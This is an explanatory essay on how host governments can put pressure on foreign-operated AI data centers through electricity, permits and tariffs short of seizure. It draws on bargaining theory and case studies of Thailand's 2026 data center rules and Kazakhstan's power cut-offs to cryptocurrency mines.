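# How Host Governments Can Pressure Foreign-Owned AI Data Centers Without Seizing Them

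## Why a host government has a hold over a data center it does not own

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Training builds a model, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The industry calls the chips' processing capacity compute and measures a site's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). Companies build many of these sites abroad. The country where the site stands is the host state, and the country where the company is based is the home state. Often one company owns the land or the machines and another, the operator, runs them day to day.

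A host government can put pressure on a foreign operator without seizing its data center, because the machines depend continuously on things that the government supplies, licenses or taxes. The government can withhold these things, charge for them or attach conditions to them. The operator may then change how it uses the machines, even though their ownership has not changed.

### What a data center needs, and from whom

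Chips, servers and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of a data center's upfront cost, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study of data center economics (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026). Companies replace this equipment every three to six years. The rest of the upfront cost goes to the building, electrical plant, cooling and generators. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 MW by December 2025. Such a site also holds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are very valuable but take up almost no room, and anyone who copies them has the model.

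Electricity comes first among the continuous needs. Operators want a grid connection, which is the right to draw a stated amount of power from the public network. The wait for one can be as long as ten years in the Netherlands, seven in Germany and just under three in Malaysia. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI sites. Operators can also generate their own power, as xAI does at its Colossus site in Tennessee with roughly 460 MW of gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard this as a temporary measure until a site can use the grid, because on-site power costs more in most markets and is hard to scale to the largest loads. The state still has a hold over operators that generate their own power, because turbines need fuel deliveries and emit pollution that regulators can limit.

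The site also needs cooling (which often means water), fiber links to its users, spare parts and new chips that must clear customs, and specialists, some of whom need visas. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note to investors, adds zoning, building and environmental permits, transmission capacity, power-pricing arrangements, tax abatements and approvals to process data. The firm sells advice on investment treaties, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger, but the requirements it lists are ordinary. A finished building may be worth little if it lacks any one of the essential items. The approvals come from national, provincial and municipal offices, so "the host government" can be several authorities that want different things.

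### The five decisions that make up control

Yu (2026), in *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, argues that paying for a facility does not mean deciding what happens inside it. He would ask who controls access to the capacity, who sets the prices, who governs the data and whose operating standards apply. Along similar lines, effective control (the practical power over a site, whatever the deeds say) comes down to five decisions:

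- **Whether the machines run.** The operator turns them on, but a utility or regulator may be able to turn them off.
- **Who uses them.** Someone chooses the customers and the price, and a government can ask for a reserved share or bar certain users.
- **What runs on them.** This covers the choice between training and inference, which models the site hosts and what those models may tell people.
- **Who has physical and administrator access.** A person with administrator rights may be able to read customers' data, copy weights or lock out everyone else. Rules on inspection and local staffing bear on this decision.
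- **Who gets the income.** Taxes, fees, a compulsory local partner and limits on sending money abroad all divert some of it.

Germany's exit from nuclear power is an example of a government taking control of how an asset is used without taking ownership. In 2011 the government sped up the phase-out, forcing two plants in which the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall had invested to close early. Germany did not take Vattenfall's stake, but the company could no longer decide whether the plants ran, and it lost the income from them. Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion in arbitration, and in March 2021, according to Quinn Emanuel, Germany agreed to pay it €1.425 billion to settle.

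The German case is also limited as a guide to data centers, because a government that can cut the power can stop the machines but cannot thereby use them itself. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty over such systems as operational control, meaning the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it, validate them and act. By that standard, being able to shut a data center down gives a government little control. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a host does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains on its soil, and that a model running locally falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it. A state that wants a say over users, workloads or access therefore usually needs the operator's cooperation, and it can use its hold over power and permits to bargain for it.

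### How often a foreign company runs the site

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study led from the research organization RAND, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) counted the operators of data centers outside the United States. In mid-2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. Where it returned nothing clear, they used ordinary searches and industry databases, and they reviewed every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Because chip counts are seldom public, they used investment value as a rough stand-in for compute.

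| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Chinese company, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the value. That figure seems to combine all American and Chinese operators, including Chinese firms in China, which are not foreign there. Without those firms, the share is closer to half. The true share could well be higher, because more than a third of the value has no known operator, and US firms run about 75 percent of the rest. The search for "sovereign" projects may also favor government-backed sites over purely commercial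 ones, and the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf campuses were announced. About 12 percent of the projects had reported setbacks, often political or regulatory, but that number does not separate pressure on an operator from ordinary trouble.

The host government claims authority over a foreign-operated data center because the site is on its territory, and the operator's home government claims it because the company is its national. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. Richardson and colleagues calculate that Washington might assert some legal claim over 76 percent of the world's compute. They start with an estimate that 54 percent is inside the United States, then add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. They caution that a legal claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement,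 the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments. An operator under pressure from its host may therefore get help from its home government, or face further demands from it.

### Why the host's position improves once the site exists

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon gave the standard account of how the relationship between a host government and a foreign investor changes, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before it invests, a multinational can choose among several countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine or an oil field, it cannot take the asset away, and the asset becomes a kind of hostage. Meanwhile, profits flow abroad, local firms learn the trade, and the government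 comes to think that it is getting less from the deal than it gives. It then asks for new terms, which may be anything from a higher tax to complete expropriation. Scholars first applied the theory to the seizures of foreign mines and oil operations in developing countries in the 1970s.

Economists who study contracts between firms call a similar problem hold-up. It can arise when one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a particular relationship than anywhere else. No contract can cover every circumstance, so when something unforeseen happens, the other party can demand a better deal, knowing that the investor has no equally good alternative.

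In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define ownership of an asset as holding the residual rights of control over it, meaning all the rights that a contract does not list. In their example, a publisher has contracted with a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants another run, which the contract does not cover. The owner of the press decides whether to print it and can charge for agreeing.

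In their formal model, two firms each choose an investment, *a*, at the start. Later, each asset's owner chooses how to use it, *q*, a decision too complicated to write into the first contract. By then the circumstances are clear and the parties can renegotiate at no cost, so they agree on the efficient use of the assets whoever owns them. Ownership still affects how they split the gain, and a firm that expects a poor split will invest differently at the outset. Similarly, an operator that expects its host country to pressure it later may build a smaller site or keep its best chips at home, and the host loses investment it wanted.

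In this theory, the owner holds all the rights that it has not given away and that "the government or some other party has not taken by force." A data center operator may own every chip in the building and still depend on a power line that belongs to a state utility. The state is then in the printer's position with respect to electricity, but unlike a printer, it can also change the law under which the contract was made.

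These theories fit a data center's building very well and its chips less well. As Quinn Emanuel points out, a software business can move its staff or its workloads, whereas a campus tied to one point on the grid, one water system and one set of permits generally has to stay. The chips hold most of the value, and at least some of them can be moved. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) observes that thieves could carry off standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, while the Cerebras WSE-3 would be much harder to steal. An owner could therefore ship standalone chips abroad, but it would need customs clearance from the host government and an empty building with a grid connection elsewhere, and such buildings are scarce worldwide. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* makes the general point that power, cooling, latency (the delay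 before a user gets an answer) and reliability all limit where compute can go.

The short life of the chips both strengthens and weakens the host's hold. It makes every idle month expensive. If a chip has a useful life of four years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their cost breakdown, a six-month stoppage uses up an eighth of it. But the chips also lose value over time, and after a few years the operator must decide whether to send new ones. The host then has to attract investment again. So the bargain need not shift permanently in the host's favor, as it did in Vernon's account. The host should be strongest just after a delivery of new chips and weaker as the next one comes due.

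Later research on Vernon's theory gives some support to this. Eden and colleagues report much weaker support for the theory in manufacturing than in mining and oil, especially in high-technology sectors, where a company that kept bringing in new technology could keep its bargaining power. A study of foreign car makers in Mexico found that the government was strongest at the time of entry, when the companies most wanted access to the market. In India between 1973 and 1985, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better able to keep their terms. AI chips look more like this kind of asset than like a copper mine, although the substation and grid connection look more like the mine.

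Brookings extends the argument from companies to countries in an August 2026 scoping paper, the first in a series that Google's philanthropic arm is helping to fund. If a large part of the American AI industry came to rely on sites abroad, host states could gain "structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. The cost of relocation would make that leverage hard to undo. Brookings compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it calls the comparison imperfect. It leaves the likelihood of such scenarios to later papers, but says the danger will vary with who operates the site, what work the site does and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. A country that hosts copies of a service that other sites could take over has much less leverage than one that hosts a large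 share of all training.

### When a threat works

A small bargaining model helps to keep the conditions apart. A government makes a demand. Let *C* be what it would cost the operator to comply, *L* the loss the operator would suffer if the government carried out its threat, and *p* the probability, in the operator's eyes, that a refusal would lead to that. The operator complies when

*C* < *p* × *L*.

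The government, once refused, must also find it worthwhile to act. Carrying out the threat brings it a gain *G*: electricity for other users, perhaps, or a reputation for toughness that will be useful with the next operator. It also has a cost *K*, such as lost taxes and power sales, investors who go elsewhere, or retaliation by the home state. The threat is credible only if

*K* < *G*.

An operator that knew both figures would set *p* near zero whenever *K* was the larger of the two. Usually it has to guess, so a government can sometimes get its way with a threat it would not carry out.

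The numbers in this example are invented. A government wants an operator to reserve some of its chips for local customers at a discount, which would cost the operator $100 million. If the operator refuses, the government threatens to cut the power, which would cost the operator $500 million. The operator puts the chance of a cut at 40 percent, so its expected loss from refusing is 0.4 × $500 million, or $200 million, and it gives in. It would refuse if it thought the chance was below 20 percent. Suppose the power cut would bring the government gains worth $90 million and cost it $60 million (*K*). The threat is credible because the gains exceed the cost. If the home state then announces tariffs that would cost the host a further $50 million, *K* rises to $110 million and the threat is no longer credible.

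Being able to leave also reduces how much the operator can lose by refusing. If it could move its chips and start again elsewhere for a total of $200 million, that would be the most it could lose. Its expected loss from refusing would then be $80 million, and it would be better off refusing.

Real figures for *L* are hard to find, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a hypothetical 100 MW site in the United States with a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling electricity prices would reduce that value by $441 million, and a one-year delay in opening would reduce it by $543 million. At full capacity the site would bring in nearly $200 million a month, so a three-month shutdown would cost close to $600 million in revenue, more than the lifetime cost of doubled power prices. The comparison is rough, because lost revenue is not quite the same as lost value and the researchers trust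 their trends more than any single number. Still, it suggests that an operator can tolerate a higher tariff for a long time but a disconnection only briefly. The figures also suggest that permits give a host the most leverage before the site opens, though the operator may have little at stake in the chips at that stage, since they typically arrive near the end of construction.

Companies can influence every term in the model. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built up allies in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investments. Anaconda, which had no allies in the country, got nothing. In Canada, the foreign oil companies defeated the National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs out and canceling new investments. Eden and colleagues, who describe both cases, also conclude that companies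 and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies. An operator should therefore include in *C* the demands that may follow if it gives in to the first.

### Coercion, regulation and indirect expropriation

Coercion is a demand backed by a threat to make the operator worse off if it refuses. The closest legal definition is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), though it covers only pressure by foreign states on the Union and its members, not pressure on companies. Under the regulation, a country engages in coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to obtain, prevent or change a particular act. Officials must also weigh whether the country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognized concern. Applied to data centers, this test requires evidence that the government made a request to the operator and that the penalty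 depends on the answer. A large loss does not prove coercion, even if the victim is foreign.

Ordinary regulation can hurt just as much. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator stopped new data center connections to the grid in the Dublin region. In December 2025 it effectively lifted the ban, on condition that new sites have generators or batteries to match the power they draw and, within about six years, meet 80 percent of their yearly demand from renewable sources. These are heavy burdens, but they apply to new data centers as a class and serve a stated purpose. *Expropriation* (2012), a study by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, cites arbitral rulings that a state owes foreign investors no compensation for such rules if it adopts them in good faith, for the general welfare and without discrimination. One tribunal made an exception where the government had specifically promised the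 investor not to regulate that way. Officials can still use a general rule to coerce one company by offering it an exemption in return for a favor.

Indirect expropriation is a legal finding about how much the owner has lost. UNCTAD lists four elements: an act attributable to the state, interference with property rights or other protected interests, the loss of all or most of their value or of the owner's control over them, and the owner's continued title or physical possession. The state may do this in one act or in a series of smaller steps, which lawyers call creeping expropriation. In *Bear Creek Mining v. Peru*, a tribunal found indirect expropriation after the government, following local protests, revoked the decree a silver mine depended on. Most demands a host might make of a data center would fall well short of this threshold. A compulsory local partner or a quota of local staff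 can shift one of the five decisions and leave the investment with most of its value. A company may still win under another treaty standard, such as fair and equitable treatment, but the usual remedy is money, not an order to restore a permit or reconnect the power. Vattenfall settled about ten years after the decision to close the plants, and a data center would replace its chips at least once in that time.

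## Thailand, 2026: a separate electricity price and a deposit for data centers

In 2026 Thailand's government decided in principle to charge data centers more for electricity than other customers and to make them pay a deposit for the grid capacity they reserve. It also created a central committee to set the terms for new sites. As of early December, the energy regulator had not set a price for data centers, and the new site standards were not yet binding. Still, the figures are good enough to estimate how much pressure an electricity price can put on an operator, and that pressure is fairly weak, at least compared with the pressure from delay.

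### More applications than the grid can serve

In the first quarter of 2026, investors submitted plans worth 1.01 trillion baht (about $31 billion at 33 baht to the dollar) to the Board of Investment, which grants tax breaks and other privileges to projects it favors. That was 2.4 times the figure for a year earlier, and a single data center plan from TikTok's Thai subsidiary accounted for 842 billion baht of it. Rattanarojmongkol (2026), in *Monthly Deep Dive #08*, a newsletter on Thai policy, compares the planned investment with the power available. The Provincial Electricity Authority, a state-owned distributor, said in July that applicants had requested about 26,045 MW and that it could supply about 4,882.7 MW, less than a fifth of that amount. Of the 34 data center projects that officials approved in 2025 and 2026, only 16 had a confirmed power supply. The head of the energy regulator's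 office warned that the approved projects could draw nearly 30,000 MW at full capacity. Thailand's total generating capacity is about 55,000 MW.

Many of the applicants probably never meant to build. Thai PBS Policy Watch's *จัดระเบียบใหม่ ดาตาเซ็นเตอร์ คุมเข้มผลกระทบ-ใช้น้ำใช้ไฟ* (2026) reports that brokers had been reserving power and water with no real plan to invest, and that only about a quarter of the 30,000 MW was for real use. The finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, complained that some companies obtained construction permits to offer them for sale. But speculation does not explain the whole shortage. If a quarter of the provincial distributor's applications were genuine, they would still total about 6,500 MW, a third more than the distributor had.

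Thailand is mainly short of power lines in the right places. For most of the past decade, the country has had more generating capacity than it needs, and consumers pay for plants that rarely run. But the data center projects are concentrated in three neighboring provinces southeast of Bangkok (Chonburi, Rayong and Chachoengsao) that share the same transmission corridors.

### From a higher tariff to terms for new sites

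The energy minister, Akanat Promphan, proposed the special price in mid-June. Data centers would form their own class of electricity customer, the ninth, and pay more than the others. He hoped to use the extra money to hold down household bills, according to a June 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9.

On July 15 the National Energy Policy Council, which the prime minister chairs, approved a separate electricity price for data centers in principle and told the Energy Regulatory Commission to work out the rate. By late July officials were considering 5 to 6 baht per kilowatt-hour, compared with the general rate of 3.95 baht. The council also approved a deposit, in the form of a bank guarantee, of 4.5 million baht for every megawatt an operator reserves. The operator gets part of it back when the site reaches 50 percent utilization and the rest at 70 percent.

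At the same time, the council took the cost of public street lighting off household bills. Rattanarojmongkol treats this and the surcharge as a single decision, because the government earmarked the data center revenue for public electricity costs. The relief is about six satang (0.06 baht) per kilowatt-hour, or 18 baht a month for a home that uses 300 kWh. It was due to start with the September bills, before any surcharge was in place to fund it.

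In August the government changed how it approves data centers. The Board of Investment began asking for written confirmation from the regulator that power could reach a site before it would promote the project. On August 14 a regulation creating a Data Center Business Policy Committee took effect. The committee proposes the policies and standards that state agencies follow when they license or serve data centers, according to RYT9's August 2026 report. Until then investors had applied separately to the power utilities, the water authorities and local building offices, and nobody had a complete overview. *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running* (Stan, 2026) reports that a complaint in Bangkok revealed that a data center could get its permit as a warehouse.

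The committee's first meeting, on September 4, led to a pause in data center projects, but accounts differ on whether it was mandatory. The Nation's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026) describes an order covering 49 projects under construction and 117 awaiting permits. According to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects*, the committee's secretary, Danucha Pichayanan, told AFP that officials had only asked the 49 developers to cooperate and had no power to compel them. The two accounts are compatible, because agencies could hold up the 117 projects by not issuing permits but needed the developers' consent to stop lawful construction on the other 49.

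On October 27 the committee agreed on seven size tiers, from below 0.5 MW to 200 MW and above, and on minimum standards that grow stricter with size. The standards cover location and fuel storage, connections to the power and water networks, an environmental code of practice, and the site's contribution to the economy and society, according to Poosuwan (2026) in the Thai news site ThaiPublica. The Cabinet approved the policy on November 10. Sites above 20 MW will have to be in industrial zones, while smaller ones may stay in commercial districts if they follow the code. Officials still plan to consult on the details.

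| Measure | Latest decision | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate electricity price | Energy council approved it in principle, July 15 | No rate set |
| Lower rate for clean power | Policy committee backed the idea, October 1 | No figures announced |
| Deposit per reserved megawatt | Energy council approved it in principle, July 15 | Amount and refund terms known |
| Power check before investment promotion | Board of Investment introduced it, August | In use |
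| Policy committee | Regulation took effect, August 14 | In force |
| Size tiers and minimum standards | Cabinet approved them, November 10 | Policy only, until agencies change their own rules |
| Direct purchase of renewable power | Government reportedly lifted the pilot's ceiling, July | No contract signed as of late August |

The committee expects the agencies to take 8 to 12 months to rewrite their rules, so the new rules should be ready in the second half of 2027. But Danucha expects new applications to open in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026), a Reuters report. For some months, officials may therefore be judging applicants by standards that have no legal force of their own, and an applicant who objects will have little to cite in support.

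### What a higher price does to a 100 MW site

The regulator's most recent decision sets no separate rate for data centers. The Nation's *Thai household power rates frozen, business tariffs rise in 2027* (2026) reports that on November 27 the regulator fixed average prices for January to April 2027 at 3.86 baht per kilowatt-hour for homes, small businesses and farm pumps, and 4.73 baht for all other users. Unless the regulator adds a separate class, a large data center will pay the higher price, as a factory does.

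A 100 MW site running at full load all year uses 100 × 8,760 hours, or 876 GWh, so every extra baht per kilowatt-hour costs it 876 million baht a year. A surcharge of 1 to 2 baht, roughly the gap between the range under discussion in July and the general rate at the time, would cost 0.9 to 1.8 billion baht ($27 million to $53 million). The ordinary business price has since risen to 4.73 baht, so a data center price of 5 to 6 baht would now add only 0.27 to 1.27 baht per kilowatt-hour, or 0.24 to 1.1 billion baht a year. The regulator could also raise the proposed range.

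The chips cost far more. Judging by OpenAI's Abilene site, 100 MW might power about 50,000 of them. If we assume a round figure of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server and networking, and a four-year life, the chips cost $2 billion, or $500 million a year.

| Item, for a 100 MW site | Billion baht | As a share of yearly chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, per year | 16.5 | 100% |
| All electricity at 4.73 baht, per year | 4.1 | 25% |
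| Surcharge of 1 baht, per year | 0.9 | 5% |
| Surcharge of 2 baht, per year | 1.8 | 11% |
| Deposit, once and refundable | 0.45 | 3% |

On these assumptions, electricity is about a fifth of the operator's combined spending on chips and power. If the chips cost twice as much, every percentage below the first row halves. At the Carnegie study's revenue figure of nearly $200 million a month, even the 2-baht surcharge would cost the operator only about eight days' revenue a year, so an operator with paying customers would object but keep the machines running.

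The surcharge is therefore a weak threat. Even an operator certain to face it would accept only demands that cost less than $53 million a year. A host that wanted a large block of reserved capacity, or a say over customers, would need a stronger threat.

The power price matters more in two other situations. The first is when a company is choosing a country. Chips cost much the same wherever they are installed, so power is one of the few large costs that vary between candidate sites, and 2 baht could tip a close decision even though it is a small part of the total. The second is when a company owns the building and rents space to customers who bring their own chips. In February, Reuters put Thailand's data centers at 3,400 MW and about 750 billion baht of investment. That is some 22 billion baht per 100 MW, too little to include AI chips on the scale of the example, and it comes to 1.1 billion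 baht a year over 20 years. A landlord who could not pass on a 2-baht surcharge would pay more for it each year than for the building. The effect of the price therefore depends a good deal on who holds the power contract and what the lease lets them pass on.

The deposit for the 100 MW site is 450 million baht, but it takes the form of a bank guarantee, so the operator only pays a bank's fee and ties up some credit until the site's utilization is high enough to release the guarantee. That is a minor expense for a company that will fill the building. A broker who reserves 500 MW hoping to sell the reservation needs a guarantee of 2.25 billion baht and never reaches the utilization that would release it. If everyone in the provincial distributor's July queue had to post the deposit, the guarantees would total about 117 billion baht, so the queue would probably shrink.

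As a side effect, the refund terms give honest operators a reason to ask for less power at first and apply for more later. A company that reserves 100 MW for a campus it will fill over several years leaves its guarantee in place until demand arrives. If it applies in stages instead, it has to go back to the government each time.

### A fair charge for the grid, or a use of scarcity

Lawyers at Thailand's Energy Law Center argued for a separate price class for data centers in June, in RYT9's *Power of The Act* (2026). A data center uses a lot of power around the clock, so the state utilities have to hold reserve capacity for it and strengthen the lines that supply it. Without a separate class, they may spread those costs across all customers' bills. The principle is reasonable, and Ireland's connection rules address a similar concern.

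The surcharge does not fit the principle well. A charge for grid costs should pay for the grid, but the government plans to spend this money on public electricity costs and lower household bills. The charge should also vary by location, since a site beside an underused line costs the system less than one in Chonburi, but the reports of 5 to 6 baht include no such difference. The range was 5 to 8 baht in June and 5 to 6 baht in July, which looks more like a discussion of what data centers would accept than a calculation of what they cost the system.

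The minister also cited imported fuel as a reason, which the November tariff partly addresses. The regulator now assigns the cheaper gas from the Gulf of Thailand first to power for homes, small businesses and farm pumps. As a result, other users pay 0.87 baht more per kilowatt-hour, or about 760 million baht a year for the 100 MW site. A further premium for data centers would need another justification. The deposit is easier to defend because it rises with the capacity an operator reserves and ends when the operator uses that capacity.

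Rattanarojmongkol reads the July and August measures as a single mechanism, with the state "using scarcity as a bargaining chip." Later events give this some support, because the government began to ask for things unrelated to the grid. Ekniti told reporters that the government would weigh jobs, advanced skills for Thai workers and business for Thai suppliers in future approvals, according to kamon (2026), also writing for ThaiPublica. Technology transfer had been on the list in September. There are several applicants for every available megawatt, so the committee can pick those that offer the most. It has published no figure for how much is enough, so each applicant has to guess what the others will offer.

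Hard bargaining over entry falls short of coercion. The public evidence shows no case in which Thailand threatened to cut off a company's electricity unless it did a particular thing. An applicant that rejects the terms loses an opportunity and perhaps the money it spent on land and paperwork, but it has no running machines to lose.

The developers of the 49 half-built sites were more exposed to pressure. They had already spent money on the sites and would need further approvals to open them, so they had reason to comply with a request that officials could not enforce. Thai PBS describes operators that had stopped building while they waited for the rules. But the government seems to have asked them only to wait, and the November policy lets those with construction permits from before mid-August continue after a document check.

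The Cabinet decision came 67 days after the pause. Scaling down the Carnegie study's estimate for a one-year delay, 67 days would cost a 100 MW site about $100 million, nearly two years of the 2-baht surcharge. The study's estimate is for an American site, and the calculation assumes that the pause delayed the opening by the full 67 days, which some developers may have avoided. Even at half the figure, the request to wait would have cost the operator about as much as a year of the surcharge.

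The government also controls access to renewable power. Large cloud companies have promised to cut their net emissions to zero, so a contract with a solar or wind producer can be a condition of their investment. Thailand's system makes such contracts difficult, because the state utility EGAT buys power from private producers and resells it to the distributors. The government promised a pilot under which large customers could buy up to 2,000 MW of renewable power directly from producers. It reportedly lifted that ceiling in July, but by late August nobody had signed a contract. Areeporn Asawinpongphan of the Thailand Development Research Institute has asked the government to specify how many megawatts the scheme will allocate.

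The delay also undermines the pricing plan. On October 1 the policy committee backed two electricity rates for data centers, a lower one for clean power and a higher one for power from gas. Officials were still working on the figures, according to the Thai news site PostToday (2026). The discount will not lead operators to switch to clean power until they can buy it. In late November the business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported a move to let data centers buy directly from EGAT. That would cut out the distributor, but data centers would still be buying from the state.

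### Old sites and new ones, Thai owners and foreign ones

The site standards are less strict for existing data centers. The committee accepted that, in principle, it could not apply a new framework to operators who had built lawfully under the old one. Sites in service, and finished sites whose construction permits predate the August regulation, will have a year to meet the environmental code. Projects without such a permit must meet all four standards. Officials have not made the cutoff date clear. Poosuwan gives August 11, the day the regulation was signed, and Thai PBS gives August 14, the day it took effect. It is therefore uncertain how a permit dated August 12 would be treated.

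This is nearly the reverse of what Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts. Thailand is asking the most of investors who can still walk away, and it can do this because investors are queuing. Existing sites are protected, but if an operating data center expands and its total demand passes 20 MW, the committee will treat the expansion as a new project. An owner who wants more power for the next generation of chips will then have to bargain on the new terms, including the contribution to the economy. The data center electricity price could apply even to old sites that don't expand, unless the regulator exempts them, because a customer class ordinarily covers everyone in it, whatever the date of connection.

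The tiers and transition rules depend on megawatts, permit date and type of service, not on the owner's nationality. The burden will still fall heavily on foreign companies because they are behind some of the largest projects, especially TikTok's. The smallest tier, which is not supervised, consists largely of in-house facilities such as those of Thai banks. A Thai operator may also find it easier to show local jobs and suppliers. None of this is evidence that officials favor Thai owners, and the test will be whom they admit in 2027.

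The definition in the October policy may matter more than the owner's nationality. It covers only data centers that serve outside customers, although in September the committee had meant to include those that companies build for their own use. Read literally, the definition would exclude a very large site that a foreign platform ran solely for its own group, which is very unlikely to be intended.

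For the sites it covers, the policy moves authority over new sites from scattered utilities and building offices to the committee and a one-stop office in the digital ministry. This gives the government more control over whether a new site ever runs, and a share of the income if it sets a surcharge. The policy does not let the government decide who rents the machines, which models run on them or who holds the administrator passwords. The ministry's planned dashboard will show each site's location, water source and power supply, but nothing about its customers. Thailand also has not used its strongest leverage over a working site, the electricity supply, as Kazakhstan did when it cut off its cryptocurrency mines.

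## Kazakhstan, 2021 to 2023: cutting off the power of cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of specialized computers that compete with others worldwide to earn new coins, usually bitcoin, by making trillions of guesses a second. It resembles an AI data center to a grid operator because both use very large amounts of power day and night and can connect to the grid faster than anyone can build a power plant.

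Kazakhstan's national grid company, KEGOC, cut off electricity to cryptocurrency mines in January 2022, and most of them never got it back on the old terms. By 2023 the government had replaced the cut-off with taxes, licenses and quotas that miners had to accept to operate. By then, most foreign owners had moved their machines elsewhere or abandoned them.

### Shortage and cut-off

Miners began to arrive in 2017 for cheap coal power and empty Soviet-era industrial buildings, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023), by the journalist Peter Guest. Kazakh companies such as Enegix and Xive built and ran the sites, and foreign clients shipped in machines for them to host. The coins went to the clients' accounts abroad. When China cracked down on mining in May 2021, container loads of equipment crossed the border into Kazakhstan. Rauchs,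 of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, put the country's share of the world's bitcoin mining at 8.2 percent at the end of April and 18.1 percent at the end of August, second only to the United States.

Electricity use grew 8 percent between January and October 2021, about four times the usual yearly rate. Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Who Flocked to Kazakhstan Now See ‘Zero Potential’* (2021) reports that about 50 registered mines were drawing almost 700 MW by October. The energy ministry attributed another 250 MW to unregistered, or gray, mines, though the digital development minister later said their use had peaked above 1,000 MW.

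Miners were not the only cause of the shortage. In October the country's largest power station shut down two units for maintenance. Their combined capacity was 1,000 MW, more than all the registered mines were using. According to QazaqGreen's *Mining Gambit* (2022), KEGOC listed frequent breakdowns at power plants as a main factor. McGregor's *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (2021) explains that it was also hard to move power to the south from regions with plenty of it.

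According to Kumenov, in *Kazakhstan to restrict crypto miners amid power shortages*, the energy minister proposed limiting each mine to 1 MW and the whole industry to 100 MW. After a public consultation, the ministry dropped its planned restriction order and instead amended the rules so that KEGOC could reduce supply to miners during a shortage. A fixed limit would have closed most of the mines, but the amended rules made their supply less predictable because it depended on KEGOC's day-to-day judgment.

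KEGOC started rationing on October 15, after three large coal plants shut down. Xive hosted clients' machines at a metallurgical site in Taraz, in the south. It had received an inquiry about its operations in September, and staff at the site filled out the government's paperwork. The power then began to go out, first about half the time, then 80 percent of the time, and after a few weeks completely. Xive closed the 10 MW facility in November. If the paperwork prompted the cuts, as the sequence suggests, the companies that declared themselves were the easiest to cut off.

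CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022) reports that a KEGOC memo dated January 21, 2022, canceled all planned supply to miners from January 24 to the end of the month. The miners' association said the power had already stopped on January 17 and estimated the industry's losses at about $1 million a day, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*. On January 25 a major transmission line failed and a blackout spread across the region. The association's president said miners were not to blame this time. If they were already off, they can hardly have caused the blackout, although they had certainly contributed to the autumn shortage.

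The government also had political reasons to act. Protests over fuel prices had grown that month into a revolt against corruption and the former president's circle, and at least 225 people died. Some of the gray mines belonged to well-connected people, and the financial police later listed the former president's brother among those who had shut theirs down.

In February inspectors disconnected illegal mines using 202 MW, in addition to KEGOC's existing 380 MW limits on miners, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The government counted 34 illegal sites, while QazaqGreen's article lists 13 farms for the same 202 MW. In March the authorities announced that they had closed 106 mines and seized 67,000 machines worth $193 million. Registered miners generally kept their machines but had little or no power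 to run them.

### From an emergency to a set of conditions

Kazakhstan had already passed a law in June 2021 that imposed a surcharge on miners' electricity of 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour, about a fifth of a US cent, from January 1, 2022 (PwC, *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan*). If all 700 MW of registered mines had run all year, the surcharge would have raised about $13 million. In February 2022, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the rate "negligible" and told the government to raise it.

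In the same month he said miners could stay if they got a license, paid an adequate price for power, declared their income, paid taxes and started green energy projects. A draft order in March proposed relaxing the supply restrictions so that companies could be reconnected if they met criteria including tax registration, customs papers for imported machines and a grid connection that KEGOC had agreed to.

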